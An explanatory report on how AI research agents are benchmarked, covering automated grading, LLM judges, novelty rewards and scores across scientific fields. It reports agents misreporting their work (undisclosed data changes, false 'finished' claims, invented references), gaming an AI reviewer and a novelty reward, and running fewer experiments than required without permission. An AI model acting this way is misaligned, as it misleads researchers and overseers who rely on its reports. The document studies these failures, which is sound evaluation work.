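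Some of the systems' papers also did not disclose changes to the data. The researchers had deliberately mislabelled 20% or 30% of the test examples, so a sound method should have scored no more than about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist reported 100% in three of its 20 runs. It had used only part of the data or made up its own, and its papers did not always say so. But Luo and colleagues found no evidence that either system deliberately picked flattering metrics, so these failures may be due to carelessness rather than deceit.

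Readers of the finished paper would be unlikely to notice these mistakes. The researchers asked a language model whether a project contained a particular flaw, when half of the projects did. It was right 51% of the time when given only the paper, which is no better than guessing, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code. Both systems date from 2025, and newer ones may make fewer of these mistakes, but peer reviewers usually see only the paper and would need the logs to tell.

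### Announcing that the work is done

*FrontierChallenge* (Su, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve models 97 research tasks, each with fixed data and a list of required outputs. In one task, the agent gets 18 microscope images of cells closing a wound. It has to measure how fast the gap closes and deliver a program, two tables, two graphs and a report. A run passes only if it meets every requirement. The two best models each passed 20 tasks (20.6%), although the highest average score for partial progress was 87.9 out of 100.

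Of the 970 runs in Claude Code, 849 failed, and 641 of these (75.5%) ended with a message saying the work was finished. So did 90.1% of the successful runs. Only about one in seven of the roughly 750 runs that ended this way had passed, compared with one in eight of all runs, so the message was almost no help in judging whether a run had passed.

Many of these agents may have believed what they wrote. They couldn't see the grading program, and a run could fail because of one missing detail. Su and colleagues also counted wording, which may not always have amounted to a claim that everything was right. But 61% of the runs that scored below 50 ended in the same way, and they had missed much more than a detail. (The researchers belong to the team behind Apodex 1.1, one of the models tested, but it passed at most 12.4% of the tasks, so there is little sign of favouritism.)

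Agents behave similarly on problems that nobody has solved. *Into the Unknown* (2026) reports that every submission was incomplete or fell short of the scientists' standard, even though the agents had no time limit and up to five attempts. Some accepted a result despite contradictory evidence. Others, without permission, ran fewer experiments than required or substituted an easier comparison. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the paper after acknowledging that it had not met its scientific objectives.

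GPT-6 Astra was more candid in a EurekaBench task on how worms navigate by smell. It wrote that "No navigation mechanism has been established" and called its submission a checkpoint. A test that scores only results gives no credit for that candor, but most scientists would much rather have a colleague who admits a problem is unsolved than one who confidently reports a false success.

### Right by other means

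People don't always reason the way scientists are supposed to either. According to *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, a good scientist considers, for every result, what the evidence would look like if the hypothesis were wrong, but people don't do this without training. The paper cites a 1960 study by the psychologist Peter Wason, who told people that the numbers 2, 4 and 6 followed a rule and asked them to discover it by suggesting other sets of three. Many suggested only sets that fitted their first guess, such as 8, 10 and 12, so they didn't discover that the rule allowed any three increasing numbers. The finding that agents ignored evidence in 68% of records would be more informative if we had the same figure for chemists' notebooks.

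Ríos-García and colleagues point out that peer review, replication and the risk to their reputations help to correct the failings of individual human scientists. Developers can also have an agent's work reviewed and its experiments repeated, so it would be unfair to compare a single agent with the whole of human science.

A system might also be reliably right without reasoning like a person. AlphaFold doesn't think about a protein as a biochemist would, but biologists have good reason to rely on it because they have checked its predictions against many measured structures. A test that required human-style reasoning would wrongly fail it. However, those checks covered one kind of question with plenty of known answers, while a system with SGI would have to answer many kinds, including questions nobody has answered before.

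Good method and good results tend to go together. Su and colleagues had AI judges grade how the agents worked, including how well they stuck to the evidence and corrected their mistakes, without showing the judges the reference answers. Across twelve combinations of model and harness, these grades correlated at 0.83 with the pass rate. But Grok 4.6 passed 20 tasks with only the fifth-best grade, while Claude Opus 5 passed 17 with the best. The correlation also doesn't show that good method caused the success, since stronger models may simply be better at both.

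A sensible compromise is to require that a system's conclusions depend on the evidence, without prescribing how it should reason. Zhang and Li take this approach in their test with altered gene data.

### Telling a dependable method from luck

Zhang and Li prove that the record of a single run can't show whether the answer depended on the evidence. For any record, there could be two agents that produce it from the original data, though only one would change its answer if the data pointed the other way. Anyone who sees only that record has to give both agents the same grade. The written reasoning doesn't solve the problem, because it may not reflect what produced the answer. The tester has to run the system again, preferably with something changed.

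Repeating a task unchanged is the simplest way to tell whether a success was luck. Suppose one system always solves the same half of the tasks, while another has a 50% chance of solving any task on each attempt. Both average 50% on a single attempt. On a task picked at random, the first has a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row and the second only about 6%. When Ríos-García and colleagues had agents identify unknown ions and molecules, the chance of four successes in a row was below 10%.

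A model can also be consistent because it remembers the answers. With the gene data, Claude Sonnet 5 answered every question correctly in every run, but it also got 89% right without the data. Altering the data can show whether a model is using it or relying on memory, provided the tester includes harmless changes as a control. When Zhang and Li only shuffled the data and renamed the labels, Claude models gave the same answer 98% of the time, as often as when nothing had changed. The larger shifts in their answers after substantive changes were therefore responses to the evidence.

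This test reversed the models' ranking. Claude Sonnet 5 was 100% accurate, but it gave a correct answer and responded properly to both alterations only 31% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 was 87% accurate and scored 56% on this stricter measure. Part of Haiku's lead came from cases where it changed its answer after the evidence was removed but didn't mention that anything was missing. When the researchers required an explicit warning about missing evidence, every agent scored between 17% and 28%.

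Keeping the original answer is sometimes reasonable. A biologist whose data contradicted everything known about a gene might suspect a mix-up in the laboratory. But she would say so, whereas most of the runs that kept the original answer after a reversal never mentioned a conflict.

The fairest way to test a system that reaches right answers by unfamiliar methods is to have it predict results under new conditions. In the ARC task, testers could ask for the fusion power at a stronger magnetic field than any the agent had tried, then run the simulator to get the answer. A formula that merely fits the earlier runs may be badly wrong at that field strength, while a correct account of the turbulence should still give accurate predictions. The system could pass without explaining itself in terms that people understand, but only if the testers can find out the right answer.

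## Can open-ended research be graded?

A simulator can show whether a prediction about a fusion reactor is right. But much of what scientists produce, such as proposals, explanations and papers on unsettled questions, is harder to grade. Testers can use an answer key or a judge, but both have serious drawbacks.

To use an answer key, testers pick a question that scientists have already answered and compare the system's work with theirs. Two people who mark with the same key will usually give the same grade, and elegant writing won't sway them. But a key rewards a system for recovering what people already know. In tests for *IdeaTaste*, an LLM judge compared AI proposals with papers from 2026 and found that fewer than one pair in a thousand shared the same whole idea. If any one of those papers were the key, almost every proposal would fail, including the good ones.

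A judge can recognise a good idea that isn't in an answer key. But judges disagree with one another, and a system may learn to please them instead of learning to do science. Some tests combine answer keys with judgement. ResearchClawBench, for example, bases its rubrics on a hidden paper but gives extra marks for better evidence than the paper's.

### Half votes, half formula

SGI-Bench also uses both methods when it grades ideas. Three language models act as judges, each voting twice between the system's idea and the expert's. The share of votes the system's idea wins makes up half of each rating, and the other half is computed. The scores below combine the two halves.

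| Rating | What the formula measures | GPT-5 | o3 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | How many of the expert's three to five keywords appear | 40.92 | 29.42 | 26.12 |
| Novelty | How much the idea differs from earlier work | 76.08 | 73.74 | 49.36 |
| Detail | Whether all the required parts are there, with a penalty for repetition | 85.72 | 58.22 | 47.09 |
| Feasibility | How closely the plan resembles the expert's | 18.87 | 22.90 | 20.58 |

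Two of the formulas give an idea a higher score the more it resembles the expert's, and a third gives it a higher score the more it differs from earlier work. The surest way to score well on all three is to propose the expert's idea, so a task meant to test whether a system can think of something new partly tests whether it can rediscover what the expert already thought of.

The feasibility formula is the most questionable. For each research direction, experts write a standard plan as a graph showing the steps and their order. A program extracts the same kind of graph from the system's idea and measures how similar the two graphs are. According to *Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows*, an idea with low similarity departs from accepted ways of solving the problem "and is therefore infeasible".

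A research plan can share few steps with an expert's plan and still work, as the history of stomach ulcers shows. In the early 1980s most doctors blamed ulcers on stress and stomach acid. An expert's plan for a better treatment might have been to choose a drug that reduces acid, measure the acid, adjust the dose and check whether the ulcer heals. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren suspected a bacterium instead. Their plan would have been to look for the bacterium, give antibiotics and check whether the ulcer heals. The two plans share only the last step, but the antibiotics worked, and they were cheap and easy to get.

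Suppose the antibiotic plan is 10% similar to the expert's but wins all six votes. Its feasibility rating is (10 + 100) ÷ 2 = 55. A routine plan for another acid drug is 80% similar and wins two of the six votes, so it gets (80 + 33) ÷ 2, or about 57. The routine plan scores higher, even though the judges thought the antibiotic plan was more feasible than the expert's and usually thought the routine plan was less feasible.

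All 24 models scored between 14.06 and 22.90 for feasibility, and the Shanghai researchers concluded that models struggle to turn ideas into workable plans. The researchers found omissions, such as plans that relied on data without explaining how to get it. But GPT-5 scored lower for feasibility than Qwen3-8B, a small model whose plans had much less detail. GPT-5's plans may have been less practical, or just less like the experts'. We can't tell which from the published ratings, because they don't separate the votes from the formula.

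### Rewarding a model for being different

The researchers also used a measure of novelty to train Qwen3-8B on open research problems without reference answers, a method called test-time reinforcement learning. For each problem, the model wrote eight ideas, a search found four related papers, and a program rewarded the ideas that differed enough from those papers.

To compare texts, the program turns each one into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. One can picture an embedding as an arrow. Texts on similar subjects give arrows that point in similar directions, and cosine similarity measures how close the directions are:

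cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

One finds a · b by multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results. The arrows (3, 4) and (4, 3) point in nearly the same direction. Both have length 5, so their similarity is (12 + 12) ÷ 25 = 0.96. The arrows (3, 4) and (4, −3) are at right angles, so their similarity is 0. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers or more, but the calculation is the same.

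The program then works out a novelty score from 0 to 10:

novelty score = 10 × (1 − average similarity to the four papers)

An idea that scores above 5 gets the full novelty reward, and any other idea gets none. An average similarity of 0.45 gives a score of 5.5 and the full reward, while 0.55 gives 4.5 and no reward, though a reader might hardly notice the difference. The formula also can't distinguish an original idea from an irrelevant one, because both are unlike the four papers. If the problem is about RNA and the model writes about baking bread, the similarity might be 0.1, which gives a score of 9 and the full reward.

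The formula can even reward a copy. If an idea repeats one of the papers exactly and has a similarity of 0.3 to each of the others, the average is 0.475 and the score is 5.25, which is high enough to earn the reward. Papers that the search missed don't affect the score. The cut-off does mean that a model gains nothing by lowering its average similarity from 0.45 to 0.1, so the reward doesn't encourage it to move ever further from the subject, though it doesn't penalise it for doing so.

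Training raised the model's novelty score from 49.36 to 62.06, above Gemini 3 Pro's 59.41. One task was to propose a way to predict the three-dimensional shape of RNA. Before training, the model proposed combining two standard tools. Afterwards, it proposed a network with two branches, a physics simulation that could learn from its errors, and a module to estimate the confidence of each prediction. The second proposal is more specific, but nobody built it, so we don't know whether it would predict RNA shapes better.

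The starting figure of 49.36 matches Qwen3-8B's novelty rating in the benchmark, so the researchers seem to have measured progress with that rating. Half of the rating depends on how much an idea differs from earlier work, which is also what the training rewarded, so some of the gain may show only that the model learned to earn its reward. The researchers warn that pursuing novelty alone can produce implausible ideas, and they suggest also rewarding rigour, feasibility, safety and low cost. They would need a better measure of feasibility, because training on the present one would move the model's ideas closer to the expert's plan.

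In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such distances capture what scientists mean by novelty. They invited the scientists behind 121,640 preprints to rate hypotheses that language models had generated from the puzzles in each scientist's own papers. More than 5,000 scientists gave 25,139 usable sets of ratings. The researchers then checked whether various formulas could pick, from a pair of hypotheses, the one that the scientist had found more novel. Measures of distance in meaning and measures based on unusual wording both did about as well as chance.

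### How often judges agree with experts

The LLM judges in the same study were not much better. No judge's scores correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any quality, where 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated. The scientists marked weak ideas harshly, while the judges rated almost everything as fairly good, even when the researchers encouraged them to use extreme scores.

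The judges also favoured AI hypotheses. On a nine-point scale, DeepSeek-R1 gave the AI hypotheses an average of 7.30 for novelty and the scientists' own 6.20. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 and 4.36. Bao and colleagues found no support for this preference in the experts' ratings. A similar bias could inflate the novelty ratings in SGI-Bench, where judges compare an AI's idea with a person's. Using three judges reduces random error but can't remove a bias they all share.

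The scientists were also biased, because they knew the hypotheses came from AI and were more willing to pursue ones that resembled their own work. The LLM judges are also out of date, and more recent studies mostly report better results for LLM judges. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 ideas without knowing which system had produced them, and GPT-6 Astra agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with one another. A smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, agreed with them less (0.43). *IdeaScientist* reports a similar result for 50 research proposals, but *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) found much weaker agreement.

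Other researchers had judges choose the better of two pieces of work. In *Ideation Arena*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 105 computer scientists make more than 6,000 such comparisons of AI proposals. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) describes a smaller trial with ten pairs of finished reports by AI researchers.

| Study | Measure | Experts with one another | LLM judges with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
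| *InsightPro* | Correlation | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| *IdeaScientist* | Correlation | 0.56 | 0.51 to 0.59 (best three) |
| *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* | Correlation | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Chen and colleagues | Same choice from a pair | 57% | 60% to 73% |
| *The Alien Space of Science* | Same choice from a pair | 58% | 68% |

The experts' disagreement with one another matters at least as much as the judges' performance. Experts matched another expert's choice only 57% or 58% of the time, and guessing would match it about half the time. Chen and colleagues correctly conclude that LLM judges can't reliably reproduce expert preferences, but their figures suggest that a single expert can't either.

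Some of these comparisons make the judges look closer to experts than they are. *IdeaScientist* compares each judge with the average of two experts, which is easier to agree with than a single expert because averaging cancels out some of each person's quirks. If two experts correlate at 0.56, an equally good third expert should correlate with their average at 0.56 ÷ √((1 + 0.56) ÷ 2), or about 0.63. The best judges, at 0.51 to 0.59, are slightly below that. By the same reasoning, another expert in *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* should have reached about 0.61, twice the judge's figure.

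Leaving out ties also raises agreement because it removes the closest calls. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) left out ties and found that judges matched human annotators 76.7% of the time on which proposal would have more impact and 72.4% of the time on which was more original.

Judges have the most trouble assessing whether an idea would work. In the study by Chen and colleagues, only three of the 14 judges matched the experts on feasibility more than 60% of the time. In *InsightPro*, GPT-6 Astra agreed with experts as much as the experts agreed with each other on every quality except soundness, which was also the hardest for the experts. This makes sense, because often the only way to find out whether a method works is to try it. Si and colleagues found that experts' ratings of untested ideas were only weakly related to ratings of the finished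 projects, so a judge that agreed perfectly with the experts would share their mistakes.

A judge trained on experts' opinions has the same limitation. Bao and colleagues trained a small model on the scientists' ratings, and it picked the more novel of two biology hypotheses 69% of the time, while independent peer reviewers at conferences agree on which of two papers is better about 61% of the time. The model imitates current taste well, but taste changes as a field learns more, and a really new idea may conflict with current taste.

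A system can also exploit a judge's biases. When two systems were about equally good, LLM judges chose the longer proposal up to 62% of the time, depending on the criterion, and human experts chose it up to 59% of the time. Some LLM judges favour systems from their own model family, which is why *IdeaScientist* used Qwen3.6-27B as its main judge instead of a stronger Claude model.

### Grading the evidence

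People agree much more when the questions are more specific, because checking whether a plan includes a control group doesn't depend on taste the way judging whether the plan is good does. For *Idea2Plan* (2025), two annotators graded research plans with a list of yes-or-no questions and gave the same answer 88.4% of the time. The best LLM judge, GPT-5, scored 0.937 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both wrong passes and wrong failures. The judges were still too lenient, wrongly passing plans more often than they wrongly failed them.

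Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TRUTHINSIGHTBENCH*, apply this approach to whole findings. Their benchmark has 40 tasks in ten fields, each built from a published study. The agent gets the study's data and a neutral goal, but not the study's conclusions or methods, and has to decide what the data support. An LLM judge then checks each finding against 29 items and marks each item as met, partly met or not met. Most items give no credit for proposing a test that the agent hasn't run.

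| What the items check | Points available | Share earned |
|---|---|---|
| Whether others can trace and verify the evidence | 45 | 78–81% |
| Whether the result survives changes in the data or method | 15 | 9–14% |
| Whether the agent ruled out simpler or rival explanations | 15 | 11–16% |
| Whether the result holds in other data | 10 | Less than 1% |
| Whether the claim is new | 10 | 83–87% |
| Whether the agent names a future test that could refute it | 5 | 29–33% |

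The score for a task depends mainly on the agent's two best findings:

task score = 0.6 × best finding + 0.2 × second-best finding + bonuses − penalties

Suppose an agent's best finding scores 60 and its second-best 45. These contribute 36 + 9 = 45 points. The agent gets 6 more for having two findings above 40. If one of them matches one of the two hidden findings from the original study, it gets another 5, for a total of 56. Matching the study can add at most 10 points, so an agent can do well with a conclusion that the original scientists never reached. An agent loses 5 points for a claim that its own results contradict.

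Four agent programs, all running the same DeepSeek model, averaged between 58.4 and 60.3. They kept good records and made new claims, but they rarely checked whether a claim could be wrong. In one chemistry task, for example, the curves contain sharp spikes that look like a new physical effect but may come from interpolation, the method used to fill in values between the measured points. An agent can check by trying a different interpolation method.

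The DeepSeek model was mid-range and had its reasoning mode switched off, so these results don't show that the best models of late 2026 would do as badly. Some tasks also include only one dataset, which makes it hard to show that a result holds on other data.

A bigger problem is that none of the six categories measures importance. An agent that perfectly documents a trivial new fact could get 55 points for evidence and novelty without running any controls, while a discovery that would change a field might score less if its records were untidy. The weights put evidence first, which is reasonable, but someone who cares more about controls could choose different weights and get quite different scores.

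The judge's accuracy is also unclear. It made about 21,000 decisions on individual items, and combining them by a fixed formula doesn't correct its errors. Yang and colleagues plan to calibrate the judge against human experts but have not yet reported results. The low marks for controls are plausible, since other studies have found similar weaknesses, but the exact figures deserve little weight until those results are available.

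### Papers written for an AI reviewer

Grading is even harder when a system can practise on its grader. Sakana AI reports that its automated reviewer matches human judgments of papers at a leading AI conference, including papers published after the reviewer's underlying model was trained. The company concludes that the reviewer is as reliable as people at scoring new papers. That may hold for papers by human authors, who weren't writing for this reviewer, but it may not extend to papers by a system that revises its work until an AI reviewer approves.

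*ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that looks for weaknesses in a published method, tries out improvements and writes a paper. An AI reviewer called ScholarPeer then criticises the draft, and the system runs more experiments and revises. The researchers, most of them at Google, gave the system 107 problems from papers accepted at leading AI conferences. They claim that AI reviewers rate its papers higher, on average, than papers written by humans.

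A second AI reviewer, from Stanford, also graded the papers but played no part in the revisions. The table shows the results for problems from ICML "spotlight" papers, which the conference selected as among the better papers it accepted.

| Papers | ScholarPeer rating | ScholarPeer acceptance | Stanford rating | Stanford acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScientistTwo, first draft | 5.2 | 46.9% | 5.6 | 49.0% |
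| ScientistTwo, after one review | 6.9 | 79.6% | 5.8 | 73.5% |
| ScientistTwo, after two reviews | 7.6 | 93.9% | 5.7 | 69.4% |
| Human spotlight papers | 6.9 | 79.7% | 6.1 | 96.9% |

Both reviewers accepted many more papers after the first round of review, so that round seems to have improved them. The second round raised ScholarPeer's ratings again but not Stanford's, probably because the system had begun to tailor its revisions to ScholarPeer's criteria rather than fix the papers' flaws.

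The comparison with people also depends on the reviewer. ScholarPeer scores ScientistTwo's final papers 0.7 points higher than the human spotlights, but the Stanford reviewer scores them 0.4 lower. The Stanford reviewer also scores them only 0.1 higher than ordinary accepted papers from another conference, NeurIPS. These averages leave out the 21 problems on which the system produced no successful paper. Nam and colleagues accept that ScientistTwo has not reached spotlight quality.

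Nine human reviewers compared 33 of ScientistTwo's papers with human-written ones and rated the two groups equal overall. They preferred ScientistTwo's experiments and, very slightly, the human papers' methods. This is better evidence for the system than the AI ratings, but it supports a claim that the system's papers match typical conference papers, not that they beat them.

The best evidence is measured performance, which doesn't depend on reviewers' opinions. ScientistTwo reported better results than the published method on 86 of the 107 problems, with a median gain of 7.7%. The average gain was higher, at 25.2%, because of a few very large improvements. One of its methods, for forecasting quantities such as electricity use, reduced the average squared error from 0.1940 to 0.1892, or about 2.5%. The researchers audited the code behind 49 of the papers and reproduced the reported scores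 every time.

The audit also found faults that a reviewer could easily miss. Without special checks, 11 of 50 papers described a method that differed from the code, 19 of 1,840 references were invented, and one solution broke the rules of its task. The researchers added agents to look for these faults, and the final versions passed.

Even the measured gains need careful interpretation, because ScientistTwo started with each paper's problem and code, which the human researchers had to come up with themselves. But anyone can run the code and check whether the new method has a smaller error, regardless of how the system found or described it. An ecologist's ten-year study of a forest can't be rerun quickly, so grading a system that worked in ecology would depend much more on reviewers' opinions.

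## How many fields make a system general?

SGI requires ability in many fields. ScientistTwo's results all come from machine learning, so they are no evidence that it could do ecology. The definition of SGI doesn't state how many fields a system must work in, or how well it must do in each. Testers have to decide both, and their decisions affect which system looks most general.

### Average, minimum or transfer

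Evaluators can judge how general a system is by its average score across all fields, its lowest score in any field, or its score in a field its developers did not prepare it for. These rules can lead to completely different conclusions, as three invented systems show.

| System | Mathematics | Chemistry | Biology | Average | Lowest | Soil science (no preparation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 90 | 25 | 70 | 25 | 30 |
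| B | 65 | 60 | 55 | 60 | 55 | 20 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 45 |

System A has the highest average score, but a biologist could hardly use it. System B has the highest minimum score, but it drops to 20 in soil science, which suggests that its developers built it for the three subjects on the test. System C is mediocre in every subject, but its score drops little in a new one.

A strict minimum makes more sense for the stages of an investigation than for fields. A chemist can finish a study in chemistry without knowing any astronomy, but not without being able to interpret results. The argument for a minimum across fields therefore depends on calling the system "general". A low minimum in every field would fit that description without disqualifying a system for one weak subject.

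Transfer comes closest to what people usually mean by versatility, but it is hard to test. A language model's training data includes text about soil science even if its developers never thought about the field, so "no preparation" can only mean no special tools, training or instructions. Benchmarks also publish their lists of fields, which lets developers prepare. Testers could instead pick a field at random after the developers had handed over their system, test the system, and then test it again after giving the developers a month to adapt it. A large improvement would mean that the system's ability depended heavily on engineers who knew the field.

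### Scores within a field

The Shanghai researchers' SGI-Bench covers ten disciplines. *Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* reports that models were weak in materials science and earth science, among other fields, on the experimental reasoning task, which involves reading images.

Those two fields rank higher on other tests. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu and colleagues, 2025) introduced SDE, a benchmark of 1,125 questions based on real research projects in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. GPT-5 did best in materials science, scoring 0.75 out of 1, followed by 0.69 in biology and 0.60 in both chemistry and physics. Materials science can be a strength or a weakness, depending on whether the questions use text or microscope images.

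Scores varied much more within chemistry than between fields. GPT-5 scored 0.85 on retrosynthesis, working backwards from a molecule to the reactions that could make it, but only 0.23 on working out a molecule's structure from NMR (nuclear magnetic resonance) spectra, which record how its atoms respond in a magnetic field. Its overall chemistry score of 0.60 is therefore a poor guide to its performance on either task.

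Even the NMR score depends on the molecules. In *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2025), reasoning models solved 73% to 94% of the molecules when given their chemical formulas and simpler, one-dimensional spectra. When the task used two-dimensional spectra and molecules from a large chemical database, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 10 out of 50.

These differences are a problem for the minimum rule, because the lowest score depends on how finely testers divide science. GPT-5's lowest SDE score is 0.60 if chemistry counts as one field, but 0.23 or less if NMR counts as a separate field. People can therefore make a system look general by merging its weak subjects with stronger ones, or make it look narrow by splitting fields until it fails one.

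Song and colleagues argue for attention to the weakest task, since one wrong decision can block a discovery. That is plausible, but their own results show that weakness on one task doesn't always prevent success. They also had models carry out eight research projects. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows LLMs still can't do real scientific research*, several models found the best metal compounds among millions of possibilities, although they had done badly on questions about such compounds. The article also reports that in retrosynthesis, the models answered the questions well but proposed routes that didn't work. A wide search can make up for gaps in knowledge when a simulator scores each attempt, whereas a synthesis fails if any step fails.

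### Results from 2026

Terminal-Bench-Science covers more of science and uses longer tasks. Agents carry out work that researchers have done, such as classifying how lakes on the Greenland ice sheet drained, and a program checks the files they produce. Each agent tries each of the 70 tasks three times. These are the percentages of successful runs on the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science*, with the number of tasks in brackets.

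| Model | Life (19) | Physical (17) | Earth (8) | Engineering (9) | Mathematical (17) | All (70) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.6 | 58.8 | 79.2 | 70.4 | 80.4 | 68.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.4 | 60.8 | 62.5 | 63.0 | 76.5 | 63.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.8 | 27.5 | 45.8 | 29.6 | 25.5 | 30.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.5 | 23.5 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 31.4 | 22.4 |
| Grok 4.7 | 12.3 | 15.7 | 25.0 | 25.9 | 3.9 | 14.3 |
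| GPT-5.6 Terra | 7.0 | 9.8 | 8.3 | 7.4 | 9.8 | 8.6 |

Which of Grok 4.7 and GPT-5.6 Terra ranks higher depends on whether they are compared by average score or by lowest score in any field. Grok has the higher average, but its lowest score is 3.9%, in the mathematical sciences, while Terra's lowest is 7.0%. The evidence that Terra has the better minimum is thin, because Grok's figure comes from two successes in 51 runs and Terra's from four in 57.

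The ranking of models can also depend on how their scores are averaged. The overall score counts every task equally, so the life sciences have more than twice the weight of the Earth sciences. On this measure, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash leads Grok 4.7 by 15.7 to 14.3. If each field counted equally, Grok would lead by 16.6 to 15.3.

The Earth sciences were Claude Opus 5's best field on this benchmark and nearly GPT-6 Astra's best, although the Shanghai researchers had found models weak in earth science a year earlier. Part of the difference is that the models tested here are newer. But we can't tell from the scores which field is hardest for AI, because the testers chose tasks for their difficulty. Terminal-Bench, the project behind the benchmark, kept 70 of 920 proposed tasks and adjusted the difficulty to challenge Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so tasks in fields where AI is strong had to be harder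 to be included.

*LifeSciBench*, by Liu, Ho and colleagues, covers one broad field in more detail, with 750 tasks by 173 scientists. Each task has a rubric, and an answer passes if it earns at least 70% of the points. The best model, GPT-Rosalind, averaged 57.6% of the points but passed only 36.1% of the tasks. On 109 tasks it typically earned at least half the points but passed in fewer than one attempt in five. Giving partial credit can make the same work look much better than judging it by whether a scientist could use it.

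A system could be strong in the life sciences and still be a poor choice for designing DNA. GPT-Rosalind averaged 71% on connecting laboratory findings to patients, but met 47% of the criteria that required an exact sequence or chemical structure. Its pass rate was 45.1% on text-only tasks and 28.1% on tasks that included files or links.

The results also suggest roughly how much preparation helps. GPT-Rosalind, a specialised model, passed about ten percentage points more of the tasks than GPT-5.5, a general one. Its advantage was largest in explaining mechanisms and very small in constructing exact outputs. Liu and colleagues advise readers to bear in mind that OpenAI built the benchmark and both models.

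BioBasicsBench, from November 2026, tests ordinary laboratory work in biology. Its 100 tasks use raw data because, according to OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, benchmarks based on figures from scientific papers may miss the failed experiments and ambiguous images that biologists see every day. DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7% of the available points and GPT-5.6 Sol 43.8%. In one task, Astra had to count colonies, the spots of bacteria that grow on a dish. It missed some colonies and counted empty places as colonies, and its total was about 12% too high.

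The same model scored 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. This score can't be compared directly with the 66.7 because the tests have different scales. But a person who could solve those problems could almost certainly count colonies after a few minutes of instruction. In people, success at a difficult task is good evidence of competence at easier, related ones. Testers can't rely on this with AI, so they need to test more fields than they would for a human scientist.

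### The cost of checking an answer

Fields also differ in how quickly anyone can find out whether an idea is right. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that in mathematics and in the search for better programs, a computer can often check a candidate as soon as the AI produces it, at almost no cost. The AI can therefore propose a huge number of candidates and keep the few that work. A biomedical test is slow and expensive, and its result only partly settles the question. A simulation falls in between and may take hours.

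The noise matters as much as the delay. Suppose a biologist thinks a hypothesis has a 50% chance of being true, and an experiment comes out positive 80% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false. One positive result raises the probability to 80%, two raise it to 94% and three to 98.5%. If each experiment takes a month, she needs at least three months to reach 98.5%, and longer if any result is negative, while a mathematician with a machine-checked proof can be practically certain on the first day.

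This affects what AI learns as well as how people test it. A developer can train a model on millions of mathematical attempts marked by a computer, but nobody can run millions of clinical trials. Results on Terminal-Bench-Science are consistent with this explanation. Claude Opus 5 did slightly worse in the mathematical sciences than in the life sciences. Its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, released two months later, gained 51 points in the mathematical sciences but only about 25 in the life sciences. GPT-6 Astra also improved on GPT-5.6 Sol more in mathematics (49 points) than in biology (42 points), though the difference was smaller. With fewer than 20 tasks in each field, chance or the choice of tasks could account for some of these differences.

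Testers may also be tempted to cover only the parts of science where results are easy to check. They can replace a laboratory with a simulation, but the results may not carry over. In AISLE, the test with real automated laboratories, GPT-5.5 scored 90.74 for optimising mixtures in simulation and 16.46 for optimising them with real equipment, according to DeepTech. A benchmark that used only the simulation would have greatly overstated the model's ability to do the task in a real laboratory.

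But the delay depends more on the question than on the field. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes how GPT-5 directed an automated laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks in search of cheaper ways to make proteins without living cells. Over six rounds, the laboratory tested more than 36,000 recipes, and the cost fell by 40%. Feedback on this biology question was fairly quick because a machine could measure how much protein each recipe produced. Whether a drug prevents blindness is also a biology question, but answering it requires waiting for patients' eyes to age, which automation can't speed up.

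A test of generality should therefore cover different kinds of evidence as well as different subjects. Success in ten fields where a computer can check the answer within seconds would show less breadth than success in four that together involved a proof, a simulation, a noisy laboratory experiment and old observations that nobody can repeat.

### Too few questions in each field

Dividing a benchmark into fields leaves few questions in each one. For questions that are simply right or wrong, the usual margin of error is

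95% margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. SGI-Bench has 291 experimental reasoning questions in ten disciplines, or about 29 in each if they are evenly spread. For a model that answers 40% correctly, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 29), or about 18 percentage points. Its real ability in that discipline could be anywhere from 22% to 58%. Testing more models wouldn't help much, because every model would face the same 29 questions and they might happen to be unusually hard.

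Small samples can still reveal large differences. SDE averages about 26 questions for each of its 43 task types, so GPT-5's scores of 0.85 and 0.23 each have a margin of error of around 15 points. The 62-point gap between them is far too large to be luck, but the 6-point gap between its scores in materials science and biology could be.

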